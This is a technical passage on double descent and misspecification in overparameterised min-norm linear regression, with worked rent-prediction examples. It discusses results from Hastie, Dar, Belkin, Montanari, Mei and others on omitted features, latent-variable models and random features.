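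The same relation holds between fitted coefficients. Econometricians call it the omitted variable bias formula, and *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) extends it to min-norm fits with more features than examples. When one model is fitted to all features and another only to the included ones, the smaller model's coefficients equal the larger model's coefficients on the included features, plus the larger model's coefficients on the omitted features multiplied by the weights that reproduce the omitted features from the included ones. This requires that the included features alone can fit the training data exactly and that no omitted feature is a linear combination of the others. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the distribution of the data. The weights combine real correlations, which carry over to new flats, with chance matches, which do not, and a single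 training set with p > n gives no direct way to separate them.

### Omitted signal and true noise

In training, omitted signal and noise are interchangeable. If the omitted features are normal and independent of the included ones, y given x has the same distribution whether the extra variance comes from the age of the building or from landlords in a hurry. The effective SNR of the regression is

r²κ / (σ² + r²(1 − κ))

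which is 0.5 for the small model in the worked example and 3 for the large one, although the true SNR is 5 for both.

This can mislead anyone who estimates the noise from a small model. The usual estimate, the sum of squared training errors divided by n − p, has an expected value of σ² + r²(1 − κ). For the small model that is 4, four times the true noise variance. An analyst using this estimate would put the SNR at 0.5, where no overparameterised model beats predicting zero under the baseline formulas. Yet the model with 300 features does beat it, because the features it adds account for much of the apparent noise.

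Omitted signal shrinks as features enter the model, while the noise variance σ² is the same at every p. Omitted signal raises the risk through both the training flats and the new flat, whereas noise in the new flat's rent raises the test error but not the risk.

The two contributions depend on different quantities when training and test data come from different populations. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) analyses a min-norm fit to pooled data from a source and a target population, each with its own omitted features. The omitted features of both populations add to the error of the fit, but the irreducible error, which corresponds to the misspecification bias, depends only on those of the target population. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) allows the coefficients to change between training and test. The misspecification bias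 then depends on the omitted features' coefficients at test time, and the risk also grows with the change in the included features' coefficients. A larger model can still lower the misspecification bias, but it does not stop the coefficients from drifting.

### In-class and misspecification error

Dar and colleagues sort the same terms by their cause. They measure the in-class error against the best linear model that uses the included features. Misspecification error is the error that the omitted features add. For independent features, bias and variance each divide into an in-class part and a misspecification part.

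The misspecification parts are the same as Hastie and colleagues' misspecification bias and misspecification variance. The in-class parts are defined slightly differently, because Dar and colleagues also average over the training inputs. For γ = 3 and κ = 0.9, Hastie and colleagues' definitions give a bias of 3 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Dar and colleagues' definitions give an in-class bias of 2 and an in-class variance of 1.5. Both pairs add up to 3.5.

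Sorted this way, the worked example becomes a trade between two sums:

| | In-class error | Misspecification error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, κ = 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| γ = 3, κ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 4.25 |

The small model estimates its own coefficients much better, but the features it lacks add six times as much error as the noise does. The misspecification error is the omitted signal multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) below the threshold and by γ/(γ − 1) above it. Each unit of omitted signal therefore adds 2 units of risk at γ = 0.5 and 1.5 units at γ = 3.

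Dar and colleagues also plotted the four parts for their simulation in which the 20 or so strongest features also varied most. Misspecification mattered only below about 20 features. Both variance parts peaked at the threshold, but the in-class peak was far higher, because little omitted signal was left by then. Over the whole range, the misspecification bias fell by more than the in-class bias rose. This can happen even when the strongest features come first, because the min-norm fit recovers more of the signal in high-variance features than it would if all features varied equally.

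They then described the same inputs with a different set of features, and the signal was spread across these without any pattern. The features were correlated, so the split for independent features does not apply exactly. The misspecification now shrank slowly all the way to 128 features. With these less suitable features, overparameterised models had a larger advantage over small ones than before, because every small model left out so much of the signal.

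## How fast the omitted signal must shrink for a larger model to win

Whether a larger model predicts better depends on how much signal the extra features bring with them. To work this out, we need κ, the captured share of the signal, as a function of model size. Hastie and colleagues use the rule

1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a)

where a is a positive exponent. A model with no features omits the whole signal, and the omitted share falls towards zero as γ grows, faster for a larger a. At the interpolation threshold the omitted share is 2^(−a). With 100 flats and 100 features, the model therefore misses half the signal if a = 1 and an eighth of it if a = 3.

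Under this rule the stronger features enter first, but none is very strong. With a = 1.5 and 100 flats, the first feature carries about 1.5% of the signal and the hundredth about 0.27%. The rule is a convenient assumption for exploring possible shapes of the risk curve, and Hastie and colleagues do not fit it to any data.

If u is the omitted share, the four-term formula for independent features of unit variance simplifies to

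(r²u + σ²γ) / (1 − γ) for γ < 1

r² − r²(1 − u)/γ + (r²u + σ²)/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

The second expression is the null risk, minus the signal that the fit recovers, plus the variance.

### The best small model and the best large model

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the null risk is 5. Minimising the two expressions numerically gives the best model on each side of the threshold:

| a | Share captured at p = n | Best γ below 1 | Risk | Best γ above 1 | Risk |
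|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 0 | 5 | 15 | 4.91 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 5 | 5.3 | 4.62 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.10 | 4.93 | 3.5 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.21 | 4.59 | 2.8 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.34 | 3.66 | 2.2 | 3.76 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.41 | 2.22 | 1.9 | 3.52 |

For a = 0.5 and a = 1, every underparameterised model is worse than predicting zero, so the best choice below the threshold is to use no features. The overparameterised model has the lower risk up to an exponent of about 2.9, and the small model does beyond that. The overparameterised model's largest advantage is at a = 1.5, where 350 features for 100 flats give a risk of 4.33, compared with 4.93 for ten features. These are limiting values, but the exact formula for 200 flats gives both to within 0.01.

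A risk of 4.33 is only 13% below the null risk, whereas at a = 5 the best small model has a risk 56% below it. The overparameterised model therefore has its clearest advantage on problems where neither kind of model predicts well. All of these are min-norm fits, and ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower risk at every γ.

The exponent at which the two sides have equal test error depends on the SNR. It is about 2.4 at an SNR of 2, 2.9 at an SNR of 5 and 3.2 at an SNR of 10. Less noise favours the larger model because its variance comes mostly from noise once the omitted signal is small.

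### When each side beats predicting zero

Hastie and colleagues give conditions for each side of the threshold, and both follow from the two expressions for the risk.

Below the threshold, the risk is less than r² when

u + (1 + 1/SNR)γ < 1

The left side equals 1 at γ = 0 and is a convex function of γ, so it can drop below 1 only if its slope at zero is negative. That slope is 1 + 1/SNR − a, so a small model can beat predicting zero only if a is greater than 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 for an SNR of 5.

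The condition compares the signal the first feature captures, about ar²/n, with the variance from estimating its coefficient, about (r² + σ²)/n. The variance includes r² because almost all the signal is still missing at that point and acts as noise. If a is below 1 + 1/SNR, the variance is larger than the captured signal, and later features capture even less.

Above the threshold, the fit beats predicting zero when the signal it recovers exceeds the variance:

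r²(1 − u)/γ > (r²u + σ²)/(γ − 1)

As γ grows, u vanishes and the condition approaches r² > σ², so if the SNR is greater than 1, a large enough model beats predicting zero, however slowly the omitted signal shrinks. With a = 1.5 and an SNR of 5, γ must exceed about 1.97, compared with 1.25 when no features are omitted. If the SNR is 1 or less, no overparameterised model beats predicting zero, with or without omitted features.

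An overparameterised model has the lowest risk of all if the SNR is above 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, because some large model then beats predicting zero and no small model does. The condition on a is sufficient but not necessary. At an SNR of 5 it covers exponents up to 1.2, but in the table the large model also wins at 1.5 and 2.

### Why slow decay favours the large model

The four terms of the risk, here for the best models at a = 1.5 and a = 3, show where the difference comes from:

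| Term | a = 1.5, γ = 0.1 | a = 1.5, γ = 3.5 | a = 3, γ = 0.34 | a = 3, γ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification bias | 4.33 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 0.15 |
| Bias | 0 | 3.20 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Misspecification variance | 0.48 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Noise variance | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Risk | 4.93 | 4.33 | 3.66 | 3.76 |

An underparameterised model has no bias on the features it includes, so it does well if it can include enough of them before the variance becomes too large. With 100 flats and a = 3, the 26 strongest features hold half the signal, and a model with those features has a risk of 3.7. With a = 1.5, it takes 59 features to hold half the signal, and a model that size has a large variance and a risk of about 7.5. The best small model in this case has only ten features and omits 87% of the signal.

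A model with 350 features avoids this problem because it is far past the peak. It recovers only two sevenths of the signal it includes, but that comes to 1.28, nearly twice the 0.67 that the ten-feature model captures. Its variance is about the same as the ten-feature model's (0.61 against 0.59).

Past the threshold, test error falls only because variance falls. The total bias rises whenever the strongest features enter first. For a = 1.5, it rises from 1.77 at the threshold to 3.72 at γ = 3.5. Under the polynomial rule with independent features, bias and variance therefore never fall together.

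Omitting signal always raises the risk of an overparameterised model of a given size. Its risk therefore cannot fall below the baseline minimum for a model that contains the whole signal, which is 3.47 at an SNR of 5. Any small model with a risk below 3.47 beats every overparameterised model, whatever the remaining features look like. With 100 flats, a model with ten features that carry 40% of the signal does this, with a risk of (3 + 0.1)/0.9 = 3.44. An analyst who believes that the features are close to uncorrelated and has some idea of the SNR can use this as a rough test. If a few known features explain a large part of the outcome, adding hundreds of weak ones and fitting without a penalty will make predictions worse.

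### Why the risk climbs back to the null risk

For a = 1.5, the risk is 4.33 at γ = 3.5, 4.64 at γ = 10, 4.87 at γ = 30 and 4.96 at γ = 100. At γ = 10, the model already captures 97% of the signal, so further features can bring in at most the last 3%. Meanwhile, the share of the included signal that the fit recovers, 1/γ, keeps shrinking. For large γ the risk is close to

r² − (r² − σ²)/γ

so it approaches the null risk from below if the SNR is above 1. A very large model predicts almost the same as a model that always predicts zero.

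The optimal number of parameters is therefore finite. For a = 1.5, it is 3.5 times the number of examples. This is a poor match for neural networks whose test error keeps falling as they grow. Dar and colleagues consider such isotropic examples too limited to account for double descent, because the fit recovers a smaller share of the signal with each added feature.

### The same features with more data

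Under the rule, κ depends on p/n, so doubling the number of flats also doubles the number of features needed to capture a given share of the signal. In a real rent market, the strength of the features does not depend on how many flats we measure. We can hold the features fixed by setting n to 100 in the rule only, which makes the omitted share (1 + p/100)^(−1.5) for any number of flats. The SNR is still 5.

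| Flats | Best small model | Risk | Best large model | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 features | 4.93 | 350 features | 4.33 |
| 200 | 56 features | 3.95 | 520 features | 4.03 |
| 1,000 | 300 features | 1.32 | 1,900 features | 3.57 |

Doubling the data puts the small model ahead, and with 1,000 flats it is far ahead. With more data, a model can include most of the signal while p is still well below n. The large model improves much less, because its test error can never fall below 3.47. Overparameterisation therefore helps here because data are scarce relative to the number of features that matter, not because of the features alone.

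### Random order and best-first order

The polynomial rule assumes that we can rank the features by strength, at least roughly. Belkin and colleagues compare a perfect ranking with no ranking. Their example has D = 100 independent normal features with a total signal of 1, a noise variance of 1/25 and 40 training examples. The SNR is 25, much higher than in the examples above.

With no ranking, the model includes a random set of p features. On average the set captures a share p/D of the signal. Putting this share into the exact finite-sample formula gives the average test error, which for p of at least n + 2 is

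r²(1 − n/D) + σ² + (r²(1 − p/D) + σ²) × n/(p − n − 1)

Random order keeps the total bias constant past the threshold, here at 0.6, so only the variance changes with p.

With a perfect ranking, which Belkin and colleagues call "prescient", the strongest features enter first. In their example the squared coefficient of the jth feature is proportional to 1/j², so the first feature alone carries 61% of the signal. Their formula gives these test errors, which include the noise variance of 0.04:

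| Features | Random order | Strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, the test error rises from the first feature up to the threshold. The best model below the threshold has no features, so the U-shape that textbooks describe to the left of the peak does not appear. Past the threshold, the error falls until p = 100. It drops below the error of predicting zero once the model has 73 features, and the full model has the lowest error.

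In best-first order, the error is lowest with about 14 features. It also peaks at 40 features and falls again, but the best overparameterised model, with about 53 features, has an error of 0.44, nearly four times the minimum. Both columns end at 0.67 because the order no longer matters when every feature is in the model.

For random order, comparing the full model with the empty one shows when the full model wins. Including everything lowers the bias by r²n/D and adds a variance of σ²n/(D − n − 1). The full model is therefore the best choice if

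SNR > D/(D − n − 1)

provided that D is greater than n + 1. In the example, the right side is 1.69. With more features in total it moves closer to 1, so the condition becomes easier to meet, but the gain becomes smaller. If the same signal were spread over 1,000 features, the full model would have a test error of 1.00, against 1.04 for predicting zero.

The formula averages over random sets of features, and a single set may capture more or less than p/D of the signal. Belkin and colleagues bound the difference in terms of the largest coefficient relative to the Euclidean norm of the coefficient vector. If many weak features share the signal, almost every random set captures close to p/D of it. If a single feature carries the whole signal, a random set of size D/2 is equally likely to capture all of it or none.

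"Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features" finds a similar curve in a second model, without noise or normally distributed features. The features are waves of different frequencies on a circle, and both the training points and the p included frequencies are random. With 256 training points on average, 1,024 frequencies and a total signal of 1, the limiting formula gives an error of 1.78 for 300 frequencies, 0.88 for 512 and 0.75 for all 1,024. Since the data contain no noise, the peak near 256 comes entirely from the omitted frequencies.

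Belkin and colleagues connect the two orders with two kinds of application. In many scientific and medical problems, researchers use their knowledge of the subject to choose a few variables, and a small model is then better. In image and speech recognition, features are individually weak and very numerous, so nobody can say in advance which ones to keep. Using all of them also means the analyst need not set a penalty precisely. The argument for using all the features is strongest for the random order. Most real problems fall between the two orders, since an analyst usually knows something about which features matter, and the 1/j² example shows how valuable that knowledge can be.

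### Features that vary by different amounts

So far every feature has had the same variance. If the variances differ, the strength of an omitted feature is its variance times its squared coefficient. A feature that hardly varies adds little to the omitted signal, even if its coefficient is large.

Dar and colleagues vary how the omitted signal shrinks as the model grows, in simulations with 32 training examples. Each input is a list of 128 numbers, and the noise variance is 0.25. The features are weighted sums of these numbers. In the discrete cosine transform version, the weights follow cosine waves of increasing frequency. In the Hadamard version, every weight is plus or minus the same number. A model of size p uses the first p features, so it omits some of the signal until p reaches 128.

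In the cosine simulation, the 20 or so strongest features also vary most. The omitted signal shrinks fast enough that the small model would win if the features were isotropic, but here the best model is overparameterised because the variances are unequal. A feature that varies more needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same change in the prediction, so the min-norm fit uses the high-variance features, which also carry the signal, to match most of the pattern in the training data. The many low-variance features that enter later mainly help to fit the noise, with little effect on new predictions.

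The Hadamard version spreads the signal over all 128 features, so the omitted signal shrinks slowly, as it does for a small exponent a or for random order. The overparameterised models have a larger advantage partly because the small models do so badly, so the larger advantage is not evidence that the Hadamard features are better to use.

The simulation in which the small model wins also uses cosine features, but most of the large coefficients belong to features 21 to 38. These features vary little, so omitting them raises test error less than their coefficients suggest. Including them also helps less, because the min-norm fit wrongly attributes much of their effect to the high-variance features. Which model wins therefore depends on the features' variances as well as on how fast the coefficients shrink in the order of entry.

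A smaller simulation by Dar and colleagues shows how a fit can attribute the signal from an omitted feature to an included one. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, the features are cosine waves of that number, and the true function is a combination of the first 25 waves. There are 8 evenly spaced training points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Test error is lowest with 24 features, three times the number of training points.

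Signal engineers call the underlying problem aliasing. At 8 evenly spaced points, the wave that completes 13 half-turns between 0 and 1 takes the same values as the wave with 3 half-turns, but with the opposite sign. A model that includes only the slower wave therefore adds the faster wave's coefficient, with its sign flipped, to the slower wave's coefficient, and no fit to these 8 points can separate the two. When the model includes both waves, the min-norm fit divides the effect equally between them, which reduces the error. With random training points the match is only approximate, and the aliasing becomes the misspecification variance.

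### Classification

The same effect appears when the model predicts one of two classes instead of a number. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) studies the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong answers, converges to this classifier if some linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Such a boundary can exist with fewer features than examples. If the labels are coin flips, one exists once p reaches about n/2.

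If the model contains the whole signal and the features are isotropic, classification error only increases past the interpolation threshold. Min-norm regression always improves just past its threshold because its risk there is infinite, but classification error can't exceed 1, so it doesn't have to fall. Montanari and colleagues then let the model omit features. The omitted features act as extra label noise, which shrinks as more features enter the model. With 400 examples and 800 equally relevant features, the test error falls past the threshold until the model includes all 800, then rises. The second descent in this setting is due entirely to misspecification. Montanari and colleagues consider the model too simple to explain modern machine learning, since the optimal ratio of features to examples stays bounded.

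Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, analyse models on both sides of the threshold. They let the captured signal grow either in proportion to p or by the polynomial rule of Hastie and colleagues. With the proportional rule, the best model is past the threshold at every signal strength they plot. With the polynomial rule, it is also past the threshold when the exponent is 2, but it can lie below when the exponent is 5. This agrees with the regression results, where the large model wins at 2 and loses at 5. The pattern holds for logistic labels and for data in which each class is normally distributed around its own centre.

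Deng and colleagues also find that more data can make a classifier worse. They fix the total number of features at d, use the polynomial rule with an exponent of 2, and compare training sets of size d/3, 2d/3 and d. For models with about 0.4d features, the smallest training set gives the lowest test error and the largest gives the highest. At n = d, such a model has about 0.4 parameters per example, which is near the threshold for classification (always at or below one half). At n = d/3, it has about 1.2, well above the threshold.

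### Transfer learning

Transfer learning reuses coefficients from a source task to fit a model for a target task. The simplest scheme copies some of the source coefficients and holds them fixed while fitting the rest. *Double Double Descent* (2020) finds that this scheme helps if the tasks are closely related, makes no difference if they are unrelated, and harms the predictions if they are very different. The error peaks where either task reaches its interpolation threshold.

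*The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* (Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk, 2021) studies a target fit that can change every coefficient but is penalised for distance from the source coefficients, which come from a min-norm fit. The target task has 64 examples and the source task has 128. If the models contain the whole signal, the overparameterised ones usually have higher test errors than the small ones. If the omitted features follow the polynomial rule with a = 2.5, an overparameterised model can have the lowest test error of all. The omitted features add noise to the target labels and to the relation between the two tasks' true coefficients, and both kinds of noise shrink as the models grow. The penalty removes the peak in test error at 64 parameters, but it also carries over the errors of the source fit, which produce a new peak at 128.

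## Correlated features that measure the same hidden variables

With independent features, the min-norm fit recovers only a share n/p of the signal it includes, so the risk of a very large model climbs back to the null risk. But real features are often correlated. For example, rent might depend on two unrecorded variables, the wealth of the neighbourhood and the condition of the building. The number of cafés nearby, the price of parking and the exam results of the local school all reflect the neighbourhood's wealth, each with its own errors. Another such feature adds no new determinant of rent, but it improves the model's estimate of the neighbourhood's wealth, so the risk can keep falling as features are added.

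### The risk for any covariance

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the p features. Its eigenvectors are p perpendicular directions. The components of the feature vector along these directions are uncorrelated, and their variances are the eigenvalues s₁, …, sₚ. If many features are correlated with each other, a few directions have a large variance. Let bᵢ be the component of the true coefficients β along the i-th eigenvector. The signal in direction i is sᵢbᵢ².

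Below the interpolation threshold, the risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ) for every Σ. Above it, Hastie and colleagues show that the risk depends on two distributions of the eigenvalues:

- H gives every eigenvalue the same weight, 1/p.
- G gives the eigenvalue sᵢ the weight bᵢ²/r², where r² is the sum of the squared coefficients.

H describes the features alone, and G describes how the signal lies along their eigenvectors. To compute the risk, first find the number c₀ that solves

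1 − 1/γ = average over H of 1/(1 + c₀γs)

The equation has exactly one non-negative solution. Then compute two averages over H:

E₁ = average of s²/(1 + c₀γs)²

E₂ = average of s/(1 + c₀γs)²

The bias and variance are approximately

bias = r² × (1 + c₀γE₁/E₂) × average over G of s/(1 + c₀γs)²

variance = σ² × c₀γE₁/E₂

The theorem holds for finite n and p, provided that the features are linear combinations of independent variables, the eigenvalues are neither very large nor close to zero, and p/n stays away from 1. With high probability, the error of the approximation is at most a constant times n^(−1/7). Hastie and colleagues expect the true error to shrink like n^(−1/2), and they prove this rate for ridge regression, up to a negligible factor.

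When the features are isotropic, the variance and bias match the baseline. Every s is then 1, so the equation becomes 1 − 1/γ = 1/(1 + c₀γ), which gives c₀γ = 1/(γ − 1). E₁ and E₂ are equal, so the variance is σ²/(γ − 1). The bias is r² × γ/(γ − 1) × ((γ − 1)/γ)², which simplifies to r²(1 − 1/γ).

The formulas in the paper by Hastie and colleagues contain misprints. The preprint leaves out c₀ from the variance, which the published version includes. Both versions give c₀ = γ(γ − 1) for isotropic features, but solving the equation for c₀ gives 1/(γ(γ − 1)).

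### How the fit divides its attention between directions

Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, a set of lecture slides, uses an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Let λ* = 1/(c₀γ) and let

qᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*)

The equation for c₀ then becomes

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₚ = n

On average, the min-norm fit recovers a share qᵢ of the true coefficient along direction i. With n examples, these shares add up to n. Isotropic features all get the same share, n/p. When variances differ across directions, those with higher variance get larger shares. λ* acts like a ridge penalty even though the analyst has set none, an effect Montanari calls "self-induced" regularisation.

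If Q is the sum of the squared shares, the risk solves

risk = Σ sᵢbᵢ²(1 − qᵢ)² + (σ² + risk) × Q/n

The sum on the right is the signal that the fit misses. The last term is the effect of noise, which includes the risk itself because signal missed in one direction disturbs the estimates in the others, just as the signal of an omitted feature does.

For a given σ², correlation between features never lowers the variance, which is σ²Q/(n − Q). Q is smallest when all the shares are equal, and the variance is then the isotropic σ²/(γ − 1). The bias, by contrast, can go either way. Take 100 examples and 200 features whose covariance has 20 directions with variance 11 and 180 with variance 1. Solving for λ* gives 1.20, so the shares are 0.90 for the high-variance directions and 0.46 for the rest. With a total signal of 1, the bias depends on where the signal lies:

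| Location of the signal | Bias |
|---|---|
| Only in the 20 high-variance directions | 0.02 |
| Equal coefficients in all 200 directions | 0.30 |
| Only in the 180 low-variance directions | 0.64 |
| Isotropic features, for comparison | 0.50 |

The variance is 1.15σ² in the first three rows and σ² in the last. When the signal lies along the high-variance directions, the bias almost disappears, but the variance is slightly higher. Dar and colleagues found the same dependence on where the signal lies in their simulations.

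The second row is the case G = H, in which the signal has no special relation to the covariance. The bias then simplifies to r²λ*/γ, and Hastie and colleagues find that the risk curve has much the same shape as for isotropic features. Correlation therefore helps only if the signal also lies along the directions in which the features vary most.

### The latent space model

Overlapping measurements produce this alignment automatically. Hastie and colleagues study a model with d hidden variables z, which they call latent:

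y = θᵀz + ξ

xⱼ = wⱼᵀz + uⱼ

The outcome y is a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus noise ξ with variance σ_ξ². Each feature xⱼ is another weighted sum of the hidden variables, with weight vector wⱼ, plus a measurement error uⱼ with variance 1. The analyst sees only x and y. The average squared length of the weight vectors, μ, is the signal-to-noise ratio of the measurements. To simplify the formulas, Hastie and colleagues assume that the features together measure all the hidden variables equally well.

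When everything is normally distributed, this model is an ordinary regression on x. The best estimate of a hidden variable from p features has an error variance of 1/(1 + μp/d), because the measurement errors average out. Let r_θ² be the sum of the squared θ's, which is the total signal. The regression on x then has these properties:

- The noise variance is σ² = σ_ξ² + r_θ²/(1 + μp/d).
- The features have variance 1 + μp/d in d directions and variance 1 in the other p − d.
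- The coefficients β lie entirely in the d high-variance directions.

The part of the hidden variables that cannot be predicted from x acts as noise in training and adds r_θ²/(1 + μp/d) to the risk. It therefore has the same effect as the omitted features did, and it shrinks with every added feature. The model is misspecified even though the analyst has not left out any particular column.

The formulas give the following risks for 100 examples, 20 hidden variables, μ = 1, a total signal of 1 and no noise in y:

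| Features | Misspecification bias | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| 150 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.254 | 0.383 |
| 200 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| 500 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.086 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Limit of infinitely many | 0 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.043 |

The best model below the threshold has 40 features, and its risk is more than ten times that of the model with 2,000. In the examples with independent features, the best overparameterised model was at most slightly better than the best small one, whereas here its advantage is large and never reverses.

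The main reason is that the fit still recovers most of the signal. With 2,000 isotropic features and 100 examples, it would recover 5% of each coefficient. In the latent space model, the variance of the 20 important directions grows in proportion to p, so the fit recovers 82% of the signal coefficients at 2,000 features, compared with 93% at 150. The bias therefore rises only slightly. The variance falls because many low-variance directions absorb the noise, and because the noise itself shrinks as the hidden variables become easier to estimate.

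Hastie and colleagues ran simulations with 20 hidden variables and μ = 1, and averaged them over 100 repetitions. One set of curves varied the number of examples with no noise in y, and another held n at 400 and varied σ_ξ. The measured errors matched the formula. Test error fell throughout the overparameterised range in every curve, and the curves barely changed over a wide range of μ.

Hastie and colleagues measure the risk against the best linear prediction from x, which leaves out the misspecification bias. By that measure, the risk given by the formula for 100 examples falls to a very shallow minimum of 0.0420 near γ = 20, then rises to 0.0426. With the misspecification bias included, as in the table, the risk keeps falling as γ increases.

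### The limit of many measurements

With very many features, the min-norm fit turns into a regression on the hidden variables. The fit depends on the features only through the inner products between flats, which form the matrix XXᵀ. If Z is the table of hidden variables for the n flats, then for large p

XXᵀ ≈ (pμ/d) × (ZZᵀ + (d/μ)I)

where I is the identity matrix. The measurement errors of different flats are independent, so they cancel in the inner products between flats. In the inner product of a flat with itself they add up to about p, which produces the term with I. Ridge regression on the hidden variables has exactly this form, with a penalty λ = d/(μn), or 0.2 in the example. The measurement errors therefore supply a penalty of their own, which is why a further ridge penalty can be unnecessary in this model even when y is noisy.

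Overparameterised models do well in the latent space model because a regression on d hidden variables works well when d is small compared with n, however large p is. With 100 examples and no noise in y, the limiting risk is 0.043 for 20 hidden variables, 0.45 for 100 and 0.82 for 400. If someone observed the 20 hidden variables directly, a regression with 20 coefficients would beat every model in the table. The extra features are a way to make up for not observing those variables.

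An analyst can check part of this on real data. The latent space model is a reasonable description if a few directions account for much of the variance of the features and the outcome is related mainly to those directions. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues is not enough on its own, because the signal might lie in the low-variance directions, as in the third row of the alignment table.

### Random features as noisy measurements

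In the latent space model the features are linear in the hidden variables. Random features, which Belkin and colleagues fitted to handwritten digits, are nonlinear. Start with an input z of d numbers, draw p random weight vectors wⱼ, and compute

xⱼ = φ(wⱼᵀz)

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. Fitting a linear model to these features is the same as training a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. The number of features p is then the number of hidden units, and the analyst can choose it freely without changing the prediction problem.

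Each random feature splits into three parts:

φ(wᵀz) = constant + a₁wᵀz + remainder

The remainder is uncorrelated with wᵀz. If we treat it as measurement error, this is the latent space model with the input z as the hidden variables. For the ReLU activation max(t, 0), the linear part accounts for 73% of the feature's variance, so a ReLU feature is like a measurement of the input with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.75.

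The input completely determines the remainder, so the remainder is not really random. For example, if φ(t) = at² + b, the first 2d features determine the input up to its sign, and therefore all the other features. Still, Hastie and colleagues prove that such features behave like independent ones in two cases where n, p and d grow together.

In the first case, the activation has no linear part, meaning that φ(g) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with g when g is standard normal. The inputs and weights are normal, and φ(g) has variance 1. The variance and bias of the min-norm fit then approach their baseline formulas for independent isotropic features, whatever the input dimension d. The bias here is averaged over coefficient vectors with no preferred direction. In simulations with 200 examples and an absolute value activation, shifted and scaled to meet these conditions, the errors followed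 the formula for d = 100, 200, 300 and 400.

The result holds because the features are nearly uncorrelated. The covariance of two random features is a sum of powers of wᵢᵀwⱼ, the overlap of their weight vectors, which is typically of order 1/√d. If the activation has no linear part, the sum has no first-power term, so the covariances are of order 1/d or less, and their combined effect vanishes in the limit. This is an example of universality in random matrix theory, where large random matrices with differently distributed entries often have the same limiting behaviour if their means and covariances match.

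The second case allows an activation with a linear part. If c₁ is the share of the variance in the linear part, the covariance of the features is close to

(1 − c₁)I + c₁WWᵀ

where W is the table of weight vectors. This is the covariance of the latent space model up to scaling. Hastie and colleagues prove that the variance of the fit is the same as for normal features with this covariance. Their proof does not cover the bias, but *The generalization error of random features regression* does.

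Hastie and colleagues do not expect universality to hold when the input has few dimensions, and their proofs need a simple distribution of inputs. Their result for activations without a linear part assumes that y is linear in the random features themselves. The prediction problem then changes with p, as it did in the baseline, so we cannot use this result to decide whether to add features.

### The part of the target that the features cannot express

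In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari analyse a target that stays the same as p grows. Their inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target has a linear part with strength F₁² and a nonlinear part with strength F⋆². The nonlinear part is itself a random function, but the same function for every example, so it is not noise in the usual sense. If n, p and d grow in proportion, the risk of a ridge fit approaches

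F₁²B + (σ² + F⋆²)V + F⋆²

B and V are explicit functions of n/d, p/d, the activation and the penalty. As with omitted features, the nonlinear part of the target enters once as extra noise in training, added to σ², and once as an error that remains on new inputs.

Mei and Montanari tested the formula on three targets, using ReLU features, 300 examples and 100-dimensional inputs. One target was linear with a noise variance of 0.5. The other two had no noise but included a nonlinear part of strength 0.5. This part was a square in one target and a product of two inputs in the other. The three test errors were very close for every number of features, as the formula predicts.

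Adding features does not reduce F⋆² here, whereas it reduced the omitted signal when features were independent, because random features can express only the linear part of the target as long as p is well below d². A larger model helps by expressing that linear part better. With min-norm fitting, both B and V fall strictly as p grows past the threshold, whereas the total bias with independent features does not keep falling.

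For ReLU features and five examples per input dimension, B approaches about 0.008 and V about 0.20 as p grows without limit. If F₁² is 1, F⋆² is 0.5 and there is no noise, the risk approaches about 0.61, of which 0.5 comes from the nonlinear part that the model never learns. Ordinary least squares on the d inputs has a variance factor of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so its risk is about 0.63. The second descent is real, but it brings the very wide random features model to a risk only slightly lower than that of a small linear regression on the right variables, which has a fifth as many coefficients as examples.

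Mei and Montanari describe their model as the first natural one that can be solved exactly in which the best predictions require many more parameters than examples, without an ad hoc misspecification structure. The model is still misspecified, because a finite set of random features cannot express even the linear part of the target exactly. But the claim is fair in the sense that the set-up itself determines how fast the misspecification shrinks, whereas Hastie and colleagues chose a polynomial rule for how fast the omitted signal shrinks.

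### Random frequencies with noise

Recent work has extended the exact formulas to other features. Belkin and colleagues' second model, with random waves on a circle, had no noise, and their formula covered only models with more waves than data points. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, add noise and cover both sides of the threshold. Suppose there are D frequencies with a total signal of 1, and the noise has a total strength of σ² on the same scale. Above the threshold, the limiting risk is

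1 − 2n/D + (1 + σ²) × n(1 − n/D)/(p − n)

The test error keeps falling as p increases beyond n, and reaches 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D when the model includes all D frequencies. For p < n, the formula for the test error is the same with n and p exchanged.

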